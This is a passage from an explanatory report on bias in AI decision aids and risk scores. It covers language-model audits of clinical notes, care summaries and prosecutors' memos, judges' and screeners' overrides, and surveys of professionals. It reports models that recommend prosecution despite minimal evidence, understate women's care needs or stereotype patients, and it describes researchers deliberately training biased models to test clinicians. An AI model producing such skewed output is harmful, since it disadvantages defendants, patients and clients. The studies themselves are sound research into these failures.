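That comparison is not entirely fair, because rewriting many phrases changes a note more than replacing a name does. Some of the rewriting also changed the facts. A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses" it, and an appointment missed because of transport problems became a plain "no-show". A careful doctor might respond to those differences too. The scoring is also based on the assumption that more treatment is better, so the largest opioid dose received the top score in the sickle cell case.

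Even so, the results show how audits that change only a patient's race can miss bias that comes from the wording of notes. Suppose staff write that Black patients "claim" to be in pain and that White patients "report" it. Swapping the race in a neutral note would reveal no bias, but a model that reads the real notes could still recommend less treatment for Black patients.

When Huang and colleagues let the models reason for longer, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Having a model first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

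### Stereotypes behind an unchanged answer

A model can give the same answer for every patient and still describe some of them in stereotyped ways. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) looked for such stereotypes in six models' explanations of their answers to 150 medical exam questions. They added a short patient description to each question, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", and compared each model's response with its response to the original question.

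The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, flagged 3,128 explanations as relying on unsupported assumptions about the patient's group, so at least 2,031 flagged explanations accompanied an unchanged answer. The paper's change rates for individual models average 36%, which does not match the overall 20.3%. Even at 36%, at least 1,184 flagged explanations would have accompanied an unchanged answer.

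The flags are much weaker evidence than a doctor's judgment would be, because no clinician checked them and 62% fell into a category labelled "Other". GPT-4o mini flagged one explanation for suggesting that a White man might have a tumour, although this is not a familiar stereotype. The added description gave the age as 45 whenever the software did not recognise an age in the question, so one question began with a 45-year-old White man and continued with a 25-year-old woman. Contradictions like this, along with random variation, could explain many of the changed answers.

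*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that models make assumptions based on stereotypes. The researchers took details such as occupation, smoking and marital status from 958 French hospital notes and removed the grammatical signs of gender. They asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant uncertain.

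Most models tended to guess that manual workers were men and that homemakers were women. Three models adapted for medicine showed slightly more bias than the general models they came from. Some student volunteers made similar guesses, while others mostly answered "uncertain". The task is artificial, but a model might make a similar assumption when a patient's notes are incomplete.

### Summaries of care records

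In social work, a summary can influence a decision even if it makes no recommendation. English councils rely partly on case notes to decide how much help an older person needs. More than half of English councils use language models to support social workers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested summaries written by language models, using a London council's real records from 2010 to 2020 on 617 older people. He used Meta's Llama 3 to produce a second version of the records with each person's gender swapped, then had four models summarise both versions. He looked for differences in which topics the summaries covered and in the language they used for the same topic.

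Patient Safety Learning's *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long term care* (2025) reports that gender differences were largest in the summaries written by Google's Gemma. Two models from 2019 showed some differences, and Llama 3 showed none. Gemma mentioned physical and mental health more often for men and described their problems more directly. It sometimes left out women's needs and made their health problems seem less severe. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in the summaries about men.

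Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* gives the example of an 84-year-old man whom Gemma described as having a complex medical history and poor mobility. When the same notes were about a woman, its summary called her independent despite her limitations. A social worker who read only the second summary might reasonably conclude that she needed less help.

Large accidental changes to the records are unlikely to explain the results for Gemma. Llama 3 might have changed more than the person's gender when it rewrote the records, but its summaries of the two versions did not differ.

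Rickman measured differences in text and did not test whether they led social workers to offer women less care. The findings also come from a 2024 version of Gemma, and Google replied that the model was already in its third generation. Young and Matthews included Gemma 3 in their audit of pain ratings and found no significant difference between men and women, but rating pain is a very different task from summarising a long record.

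### Memos for prosecutors

In the United States, companies sell software that drafts criminal charges and legal memos, and some prosecutors' offices already use AI for this work. For *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), researchers had a widely used ChatGPT model write more than 140,000 legal memos based on real police reports about common low-level offences.

The researchers expected to find racial bias, but they mainly found that the model systematically recommended prosecution, even when the evidence was minimal or the police had clearly violated the suspect's constitutional rights. Asking it to write from the defence's point of view did not remove the tendency.

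A counterfactual audit cannot detect this problem, because a model that recommends prosecuting everyone treats all groups alike. Detecting it requires testing the model on cases that a competent lawyer would decline to prosecute. A uniform tendency to prosecute can still harm some groups more than others. If the police stop poor or Black people more often for minor offences, more of the unjustified memos will be about them.

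### Which models researchers have tested

Audits take months to carry out and publish, and companies often replace their models sooner. The table lists the main models in the medical and social care audits.

| Audit | Models tested | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, first version | GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3.5, among others | Tested in September 2024 |
| Rickman | Llama 3, Gemma, T5 and BART | Published in 2025 |
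| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5.0 | Published in May 2026 |
| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.7 Flash, DeepSeek R1 Distill, MiniMax M2.5, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM | Published in September 2026 |
| Young and Matthews | GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Beam and 12 others | Tested in November 2026 |

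Some of these models are recent. Beam, for example, came out in October 2026, a month before Young and Matthews tested it. But none of the audits in the table includes the most capable models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were offering by the end of 2026. Several of the tested models are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which helps protect patients' privacy.

Results for one model may not apply to another, or even to the same model with different settings. In the Q-Pain cases, the share of answers that gave a White man the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the configuration. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on the researchers' computer. The two set-ups also used different software, so compression may not be the cause. To find out whether its own tool is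 biased, a hospital or council therefore has to test the configuration its staff use, and test again when the supplier changes it.

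## Does a professional's judgment correct the bias or add to it?

Professionals can pass on an aid's bias by following its advice. The doctors who chose patients for the American care-management programme did this when they largely accepted a score that ranked sick Black patients too low. Professionals can also create a new disparity by overriding the aid's advice more often for one group than for another. But some overrides correct the aid's mistakes, so leaving the decision to a person can make it fairer or less fair.

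### How a neutral score can lead to unequal decisions

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants from each of two groups, A and B. In both groups, the score rates 500 people as low risk, 300 as moderate and 200 as high, and people with the same rating are equally likely to miss a hearing whichever group they belong to. The court's guidelines recommend money bail only for high-risk defendants. Judges follow the guidelines for everyone rated low or high, but override them and set bail for 20% of moderate-risk defendants in group A and 40% in group B.

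| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Bail that the guidelines recommend | 200 | 200 |
| Bail that judges add by overriding | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 260 | 320 |

An audit of the score would find no disparity, because the whole difference comes from the overrides. If a third of the moderate-risk defendants in each group would miss a hearing, and the judges cannot tell which ones, then by overriding the score they impose bail on 40 people in group A and 80 in group B who would have come to court anyway. To detect the problem, the court would have to record overrides and compare people with the same score.

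### Money bail in Kentucky

Something similar seems to have happened in Kentucky. According to the Minneapolis Fed, a formula used there from March 2011 to July 2013 gave each defendant up to 24 points, with scores of 6 to 13 rated moderate risk and higher scores rated high risk. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

A 2019 study described by The Intercept (2020) found that judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. But the economist Megan Stevenson found that the bail reform examined in that study had no effect on racial disparities, according to *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019). So even if judges applied the reform's leniency unevenly, it is uncertain whether the reform widened the overall gap.

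Albright (2025) found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the recommendation itself had a large effect on judges' decisions. After recommendations began in June 2011, lenient decisions rose by 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. Judges could already see the risk ratings, and the formula behind them stayed the same, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score.

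Part of this rise may have come from the new policy's requirement that judges consider the ratings, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone still raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. This would also explain why lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had none of the formula's risk factors, even though judges learned little from their scores that was not already obvious.

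### Age and race in Virginia's sentences

In the early 2000s Virginia's courts began using a risk score when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted to keep more low-risk offenders out of jail and prison, so the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative for anyone who scored below a cut-off. Judges could still impose any sentence they thought right.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and just below the risk cut-off for recommending an alternative to incarceration. The two groups differed little in risk, but those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

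Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young people had high scores. After the tool was introduced, their chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points. Their sentences lengthened by 12% relative to those of older defendants, compared with 53% in the simulation.

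This leniency protected young people from most of the tool's effect, but it did not correct an inaccurate score, because young defendants were more likely to reoffend. Judges have traditionally given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame. The leniency is a mistake if a sentence is meant only to prevent crime, but if it should also reflect blame, the score left out something important.

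The tool's effect on racial disparities is harder to assess. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence of an effect across the state, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But in the courts whose judges responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences became longer relative to White defendants'.

Two things contributed to this increase. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so they were affected more when judges followed the scores more closely. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with a White defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same high score.

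It is unclear whether removing the judges' discretion would have helped. In the simulation, racial disparities rose slightly, but that result depended on the method of analysis. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

### Which overrides improve accuracy

Judges know things about a defendant that a score leaves out, so an override might be more accurate than the recommendation. This is hard to test because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, and a strict judge's record can look good simply because she releases few people.

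Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided both problems in a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss a hearing or are arrested again. The researchers estimate how many would have done so if she had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the estimate is 12, her overrides made her decisions less accurate.

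The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, which let the researchers estimate the missing outcomes. Lenient judges release some people whom stricter judges would have detained, and what those people do is evidence about similar defendants who stayed in jail.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choices. The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

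The general pattern was the same when the researchers counted only missed hearings, so uneven policing is unlikely to explain it. The results were also similar within racial groups.

The most accurate judges had about as much experience as the others and, for defendants who looked similar on paper, overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance misuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

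Less accurate judges also reacted more strongly to dramatic events unrelated to the case before them. After holding a hearing involving someone arrested for serious violence while on pretrial release, they were much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. Detaining those defendants did not measurably improve the judges' results.

The evidence on how the best judges reached their decisions is only suggestive, because it comes partly from what judges said about themselves. Still, one rule on overrides may not suit a whole court, because forbidding them would make most judges in this city more accurate but the best ones less accurate.

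### Reading the same score differently

Experiments can show more directly whether people react differently to identical risk information. For *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan recruited 340 judges with sentencing experience. The same risk information made the judges less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant but more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one.

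This held after the researchers accounted for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. One possible explanation is that a judge who might otherwise treat poverty as a reason for leniency starts to treat it as a sign of danger once the hearing is about risk. This was an experiment, so the judges might have decided differently in a real case with a lawyer arguing for the defendant.

Green and Chen measured a similar effect among 554 American adults recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real defendants released before trial and estimated each one's chance of missing court or being arrested. Some participants also saw a prediction from a well-calibrated model that did not use race.

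The researchers calculated how far the model's prediction moved the participants' estimates. If c is the average estimate without the prediction, r is the prediction and t is the average estimate with it, the prediction's influence is

I = (t − c)/(r − c)

An influence of 0 means that participants ignored the prediction, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose participants would estimate a defendant's risk at 30% without the model, and the model predicts 50%. An influence of 0.5 would raise their estimate to 40%.

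When the prediction put the risk higher than the participants' own estimate, it influenced them more if the defendant was Black (0.68) than if the defendant was White (0.54). When the prediction was lower than their estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both groups.

Higher predictions raised the average estimate slightly more for Black defendants (7.5 percentage points) than for White defendants (6.3 points). This difference was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged the estimates for each defendant. It was significant when they counted every estimate separately, but that method may overstate certainty because many estimates were about the same defendants.

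Participants also went above the model's prediction more often for Black defendants (30% of cases) than for White defendants (22%). When Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' records and other characteristics, race had no significant relationship with these adjustments.

Green and Chen attribute this to double counting. The model already gives a defendant a higher score for earlier convictions, so a participant who sees those convictions and raises the estimate again counts them twice. Black defendants in the sample had longer records on average, so this mistake affected them more, even when the participant paid no attention to race.

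Seeing the prediction still made people more accurate. Their false positive rate fell from 17.7% to 14.8%, though the model alone had a rate of 10.1%. The improvement was proportionally about the same for Black and White defendants. The participants were not judges, so the experiment shows which mistakes to look for in court but not how common they are there.

### Child-abuse reports in Allegheny County

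The best-known evidence that professionals reduce the disparity in a tool's recommendations comes from child-protection screeners in Allegheny County. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the screeners' decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more out of 20 and nobody else.

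The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong data, in which some identification numbers covered more than one child. The researchers repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows the share of children investigated under each policy.

| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
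|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Screeners with the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the score, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The screeners' decisions had a much smaller racial gap than the score alone in both the original and the corrected data. The score alone was more accurate than the screeners in the original data (51.0% to 46.5%), but less accurate in the corrected data (48.4% to 50.4%). The researchers now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate.

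The researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out how the screeners had narrowed the gap. Most said the score was too high for families with long histories of contact with public services and too low for families without them. When a family pays for a private therapist, for instance, the county has no record of it.

One family, with many earlier reports and more than 50 uses of public mental health services, received the maximum score of 20. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, which made a home investigation pointless. Another caseworker wanted to investigate a family with a middling score of 11 because the report combined drug use, young children, truancy and untreated dental problems.

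Five caseworkers said they considered that people may report Black families too readily, while others said they never looked at race. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Screeners discussed difficult reports with one another, which may have moderated individual prejudices.

These accounts are plausible, but they came at least three years after the decisions they were meant to explain. A software fault also produced wrong scores for some families until December 2017. Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores in their comparison, so in some cases where screeners appear to have disagreed with the aid, they may have seen a different score.

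A smaller racial gap also doesn't prove that professionals corrected the score's mistakes. Departing from the score without regard to race tends to shrink the gap, even if the departures are arbitrary. If the county had followed the score for half the children and tossed a coin for the other half, it would have investigated about 59% of Black children and 50% of White children, which is half the gap from following the score alone.

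The screeners often departed from the score. In the original data, they closed reports despite a high score for 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all White children. Cheng and colleagues partly attribute the narrowing of the gap to this difference, but Black children were also much more likely to have a high score.

Screeners investigated about 68% of Black children and 65% of White children with high scores. Among the other children, they investigated about 45% of Black children and 40% of White children. On these figures, screeners were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child than a White child with the same recommendation. The overall gap narrowed because screeners relied only partly on the score, not because they were more lenient towards Black families than White families with the same recommendation.

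This does not prove that the screeners were biased. The high range covers scores from 15 to 20, and the Black children in it were more likely to qualify for the default investigation that the software applies to the highest scores. A fairer comparison would use children with the same score and similar allegations.

Critics object to the comparison for other reasons. The county has said it never lets the tool decide alone, so the first policy is hypothetical. The cut-off of 15 also produced nearly the largest gap of any cut-off between 10 and 20, although the screeners' gap was smaller than the score's at all of them. The writer J. Khadijah Abdurahman argues that asking whether the tool's results are fair diverts attention from the structural problems of the child-protection system.

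Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer. If children in one group are in greater danger, investigating both groups at the same rate would leave some of those children unprotected. The study's measure of accuracy cannot show whether the smaller gap is fairer, because it counts later reports and removals from home. The screeners regarded both as poor signs of abuse, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal.

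In the corrected data, the gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced and 7.1 points afterwards, so the screeners may largely have carried on as before. But a score can sometimes make a professional's decisions more equal. In a field experiment on another child-protection tool, *Better Together* (2025) found that access to the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

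### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians can check a diagnostic aid against the patient's symptoms and test results. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether they notice when the aid is wrong, in a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that they assessed the first two patients without help and six others with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had made systematically biased.

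Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% with the standard model and its explanations and fell by 11.3% with the biased one. Other studies had similar results. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which wrong advice about antidepressants made clinicians' prescribing decisions less accurate.

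The *JAMA* results on accuracy show that clinicians adopt a model's systematic mistakes, but not how much this would widen the gap between two groups of patients in practice. The researchers also chose how biased to make the model, so the 11.3% loss in accuracy doesn't indicate how much harm the models used in hospitals cause.

Good advice can help different patients equally. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing possible heart trouble. Half saw a White man and half a Black woman, both using the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the case, consulted OpenAI's GPT-4 and could then change their answers.

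| | White male patient | Black female patient |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before GPT-4 | 47% | 63% |
| Average score after GPT-4 | 65% | 80% |

Both groups of physicians improved by about 18 percentage points. The gap in treatment between the patients, which unexpectedly favoured the Black woman, hardly changed. The researchers suggest that physicians may have been more careful because they knew someone was watching.

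The trial did not test whether physicians would resist biased advice, because GPT-4 gave similar advice whatever the patient's stated race or sex. It also used one case, with 25 physicians per patient, so it could have missed a moderate difference in improvement. The two patients differed in both race and sex, so the trial could not separate the effect of race from that of sex.

When the researchers repeated the same prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes wrongly recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. Only 12% of the physicians had chosen the correct answer before seeing the advice. A later group might have received less help or become more confident in the wrong answer.

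### Giving an instruction or raising a flag

The wording of an AI tool's output can affect how much of its bias professionals pass on. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts responded to fictitious calls about men in a mental health crisis. Participants had to send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police.

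Each participant read eight calls. The researchers randomly varied whether the man in each call was African-American or White and whether the text identified him as Muslim. Some participants received no advice, and others received advice from a language model. The model was either an unbiased version or one that the researchers had trained to suggest involving the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create this bias.

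The advice presented the same underlying judgment in one of two forms. Prescriptive advice told participants what to do, for example to request police help. Descriptive advice only flagged a call for risk of violence.

Participants without advice showed no significant bias. With prescriptive advice from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 54% higher for African-American men than for White men, and 49% higher for Muslim men than for men whose religion the text did not mention. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, 54% higher odds would mean calling the police for about 40% of African-American men. Non-experts reacted similarly, so clinical experience gave little protection against the biased advice.

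With the biased model's descriptive flags, neither group showed a significant bias. But for clinicians, the evidence that flags produce less racial bias than instructions is weaker than this contrast implies, because the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for flags still includes a 65% increase in the odds for African-American men.

There is stronger evidence that clinicians followed flags less closely than instructions. A biased instruction to call the police nearly tripled their odds of doing so, while a biased flag had no detectable effect. Albright found something similar in Kentucky, where adding a recommendation to the same risk rating changed judges' decisions.

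When the model was unbiased, non-experts followed its instructions but did not measurably follow its flags. Clinicians did follow its flags, though apparently less than its instructions. An office that replaces recommendations with flags may therefore limit the harm from bad advice but also lose some of the benefit of good advice.

Flags can also favour certain goals and values over others, as *Owning Decisions* argues of descriptive systems. For instance, a warning that a man may be violent, rather than suicidal, directs attention to the danger he may pose instead of the danger he is in.

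The experiment may also have missed some of the participants' own prejudice. Race and religion were explicit in the calls, which could have made participants guard against bias. A less explicit cue, such as a name, an accent or a photograph, might have produced bias even without a model's advice.

### Whether explanations expose the bias

Jabbour and colleagues also found that explanations, which might help professionals notice when an aid reached its answer for a bad reason, did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw explanations alongside the predictions and 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were image-based, a type that usually highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model.

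The review *To explain or not to explain* mentions experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in the data for a medical cause. A highlighted patch of lung can look like a reason for a diagnosis even when the model based the diagnosis on something else.

More recent research has not found a clear benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of methodological bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

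That study tested whether explanations make doctors more accurate, not whether they help doctors notice unfair treatment of a group. Two more of the better studies measured whether people understood and trusted explanations. Trust is a poor measure of success here because people may trust a convincing explanation even when the prediction is biased.

Bias is hard to correct partly because it is a pattern across many people, while most explanations of a tool's output concern one case. A doctor who sees that the software focused on the lower left lung learns nothing about how it treats other patients. Experience with the tool may not reveal the pattern either. In Green and Chen's study, participants rated the model's fairness after 25 cases, and their ratings had no significant relationship with the difference between its false positive rates for Black and White defendants.

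Explanations of a whole model may be more useful. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide to evaluating explanations in clinical software, recommends checking which inputs have the most influence across all patients. If age, race or gender has a disproportionate influence, the model may be biased. The guide suggests also measuring how the model treats different groups, for example by checking whether its error rates are equal across them.

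The second check is necessary because a list of influential inputs can wrongly suggest that a model is biased or that it is not. Race was a useful input in the diabetes model, while the biased care-management score did not use race.

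## What worries professionals, and why does the risk fall on them?

Many professionals worry that decision aids are biased, but in most surveys other concerns come first, such as mistakes, privacy and the loss of their own judgment. How often bias comes up depends partly on the question. It ranks high when researchers list it as a possible concern, but some surveys don't list it.

Professionals also have reason to worry about themselves. A doctor or social worker is accountable for each decision she makes, but bias can usually be detected only across hundreds of decisions, and she rarely has access to the records of those decisions.

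### Health workers

*The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* (Ratnaparkhi, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 941 American doctors linked to academic institutions, conducted between January and November 2023. More than half were still in specialist training. The doctors could choose several reservations about AI, and the two most common were that it would make clinical errors (78.9%) and that it would replicate human biases (62%).

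Most of these doctors were still willing to use AI. Of the 795 who were not allowed to use it at work, or did not know whether they were, 81.9% said they would if they could. But enthusiasts may be overrepresented in the sample. The researchers asked 4,405 training programmes to pass the survey on, and only 645 confirmed that they had. Nobody recorded how many doctors received it. The doctors may also have had very different software in mind, since "AI" can mean anything from a virtual assistant to a surgical robot's navigation system.

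Health workers can evidently see bias as a danger to patients without thinking it keeps their hospital from using AI. Oleribe, Brash and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Providers’ Perspectives on Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Adoption*, surveyed 109 American health workers between December 2024 and February 2025, of whom 79 answered the questions about risks. Asked about challenges for patient care, more than half chose bias in algorithms and overdependence on AI, which the article reports as one figure. On barriers to adoption, the most common answers were poor knowledge of AI (24.7%) and fear of job losses (16.9%), and the article does not list bias among the other barriers.

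In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025) described a hypothetical tool that would use patients' own reports of their health to help with treatment decisions. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 130 health professionals ranked five possible barriers to using such technology. The top barrier was a lack of reassurance about how well it performs in their own patient group.

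That concern is close to a worry about bias, but broader. A children's doctor might simply want to know whether anyone has tested the software on children, which is a sensible question because some tools work badly on groups they weren't developed for. The eight professionals who opposed AI in health care instead gave priority to clinicians' freedom to make decisions.

The survey also included 179 members of the public, who ranked five things that might make them more comfortable with AI. Knowing that the technology worked for people of a similar background came near the bottom. About 90% of these respondents were white, so the ranking is not evidence that patients from minority groups are unconcerned.

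Pruski and colleagues also asked whether it would be worse for AI to recommend a treatment by mistake or to fail to recommend one that was needed. Most respondents did not know, but anyone who sets a cut-off for recommending treatment has to decide.

Interviews give a better idea of what clinicians mean when they mention bias. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the social dimensions of AI integration in healthcare*, interviewed 38 people in the German city of Tübingen between August 2022 and March 2023, including nine clinicians. On bias and ethics, lecturers and students talked about training data that leaves out minorities, while the clinicians talked mainly about software whose results they could not check. The clinicians said this compromised their autonomy and their ability to take responsibility. They also wanted clear rules for when AI makes a mistake, and suggested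 shifting responsibility from users to manufacturers.

Interviews with nine clinicians at one university cannot show how common this view is, and most of the people interviewed had little practical experience of medical AI. But the interviews suggest that a clinician who names bias as a concern in a survey may be partly worried about being held responsible for something she cannot inspect.

### Social workers

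*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent survey of social workers, does not show how many worry about bias. It covered 1,179 American social workers between October 2025 and February 2026. Its summary lists bias among the most frequent concerns, but the detailed results on challenges mention it only among the miscellaneous answers of 30 people. Of all respondents, 52.3% said it would help them to understand how AI affects "client bias, vulnerability, and safety", but that option combines three concerns.

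These social workers raised other problems more often than bias. Of 407 written comments, 202 expressed ethical concerns, mainly about environmental damage, client safety, confidentiality, weak regulation and the loss of professional skills. This may be partly because most of them use AI to write letters, reports and notes, and only 4.2% use it to predict risk. A social worker may not think a drafting tool can discriminate, although Rickman found that the wording of care summaries can differ between men and women with the same needs.

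Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that the regulator commissioned two studies in 2025. For one of them, *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, Rothera and Macdonald (2025) collected 203 survey responses that March, about three-quarters of them from practising social workers, and held interviews and focus groups. Fairness, bias and discrimination were not strong themes among social workers and their employers, but innovators and technical experts raised them more.

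This is weak evidence that the risk is small. Rothera and Macdonald also found that few social workers knew of bias in commercial AI models, and people are unlikely to report worrying about a problem they have not heard of.

Some social workers feared that the software would be biased against them. One disabled respondent, who does not identify with the gender they were assigned at birth, refused to use tools that would perpetuate "my oppression". But many neurodivergent social workers said AI had transformed their working lives by helping them write case records. An employer who bans these tools out of concern for fairness could make work harder for some disabled staff.

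The second English study, *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 119 articles and 44 other documents. The literature discussed bias at length, although 95% of the peer-reviewed articles came from health care. The researchers also consulted seven social workers and a project manager who had used AI at work, whose main concern was that the software misses what people leave unsaid, such as body language and context. This could also make the software unfair to some clients. If a frightened client says little, a summary based on the transcript might understate her need for help.

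### Judges

There is less evidence about judges, and the best survey of them included no questions about bias. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, sent a questionnaire to all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges between November 2017 and January 2018, and 85 replied. The questions were about the sentencing tool that Stevenson and Doleac studied, which recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders.

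The judges complained most about having too few alternatives to offer. About seven in ten rated the local supply of options such as drug treatment as less than adequate, and another 5% said there was virtually none. One judge reported a thirteen-week wait for a first mental health appointment. Three-quarters of the judges said more alternatives would change their sentencing.

The judges also worried about workload. Two-thirds opposed a rule that would make them give written reasons for refusing a low-risk offender an alternative, and one estimated writing them would take three to ten minutes per case. Written reasons would help a court check overrides for bias.

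### How bias compares with other worries

| Survey | Bias or unequal performance | Other leading worries |
|---|---|---|
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues, doctors | 62% | Clinical errors, 78.9% |
| Oleribe and colleagues, health workers | 54.4%, combined with overdependence on AI | Privacy and surveillance, 63.3% (separate question); lack of human oversight, 58.2%; ethical or legal challenges, 41.8% |
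| Pruski and colleagues, health professionals | Performance in own patient group, ranked first of five | Lack of say in development, second; freedom to decide, third |
| Borah and colleagues, social workers | No separate figure | Privacy and security, 46.5%; relying on AI for decisions, 40.8%; lack of training, 26.6% |
| Rothera and Macdonald, mostly social workers | Not a strong theme | Weaker critical thinking, 70% |
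| Garrett and Monahan, judges | Not asked | Too few alternatives to prison, about three-quarters |

The percentages cannot be compared between rows because the researchers offered different options and asked about different tools. These surveys also ran only once, so they cannot show whether worry is growing. Tracking that requires repeated surveys, such as those of the American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association.

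Privacy may worry professionals more than bias does partly because a breach is easier to recognise. Rothera and Macdonald heard of social workers who had pasted case records into public chatbots after changing the names. A social worker who does this knows what she has done and could be disciplined for it. She may never notice, however, if the chatbot then describes her client in a stereotyped way.

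When professionals in Wales ranked what would help them use AI, their first choice was national guidance that also covered legal liability, although liability was not one of the five barriers there.

Workload is both a reason to use AI and a source of worry. The health workers surveyed by Oleribe and colleagues saw help with documentation as AI's main benefit, but only 17.1% were willing to see more patients in return for the time saved. In England, some social workers feared that faster paperwork would bring them more cases. Many also doubted that tired or busy colleagues would check AI-written notes carefully, so biased wording could go uncorrected when workloads are heavy.

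### A high score for a poor family

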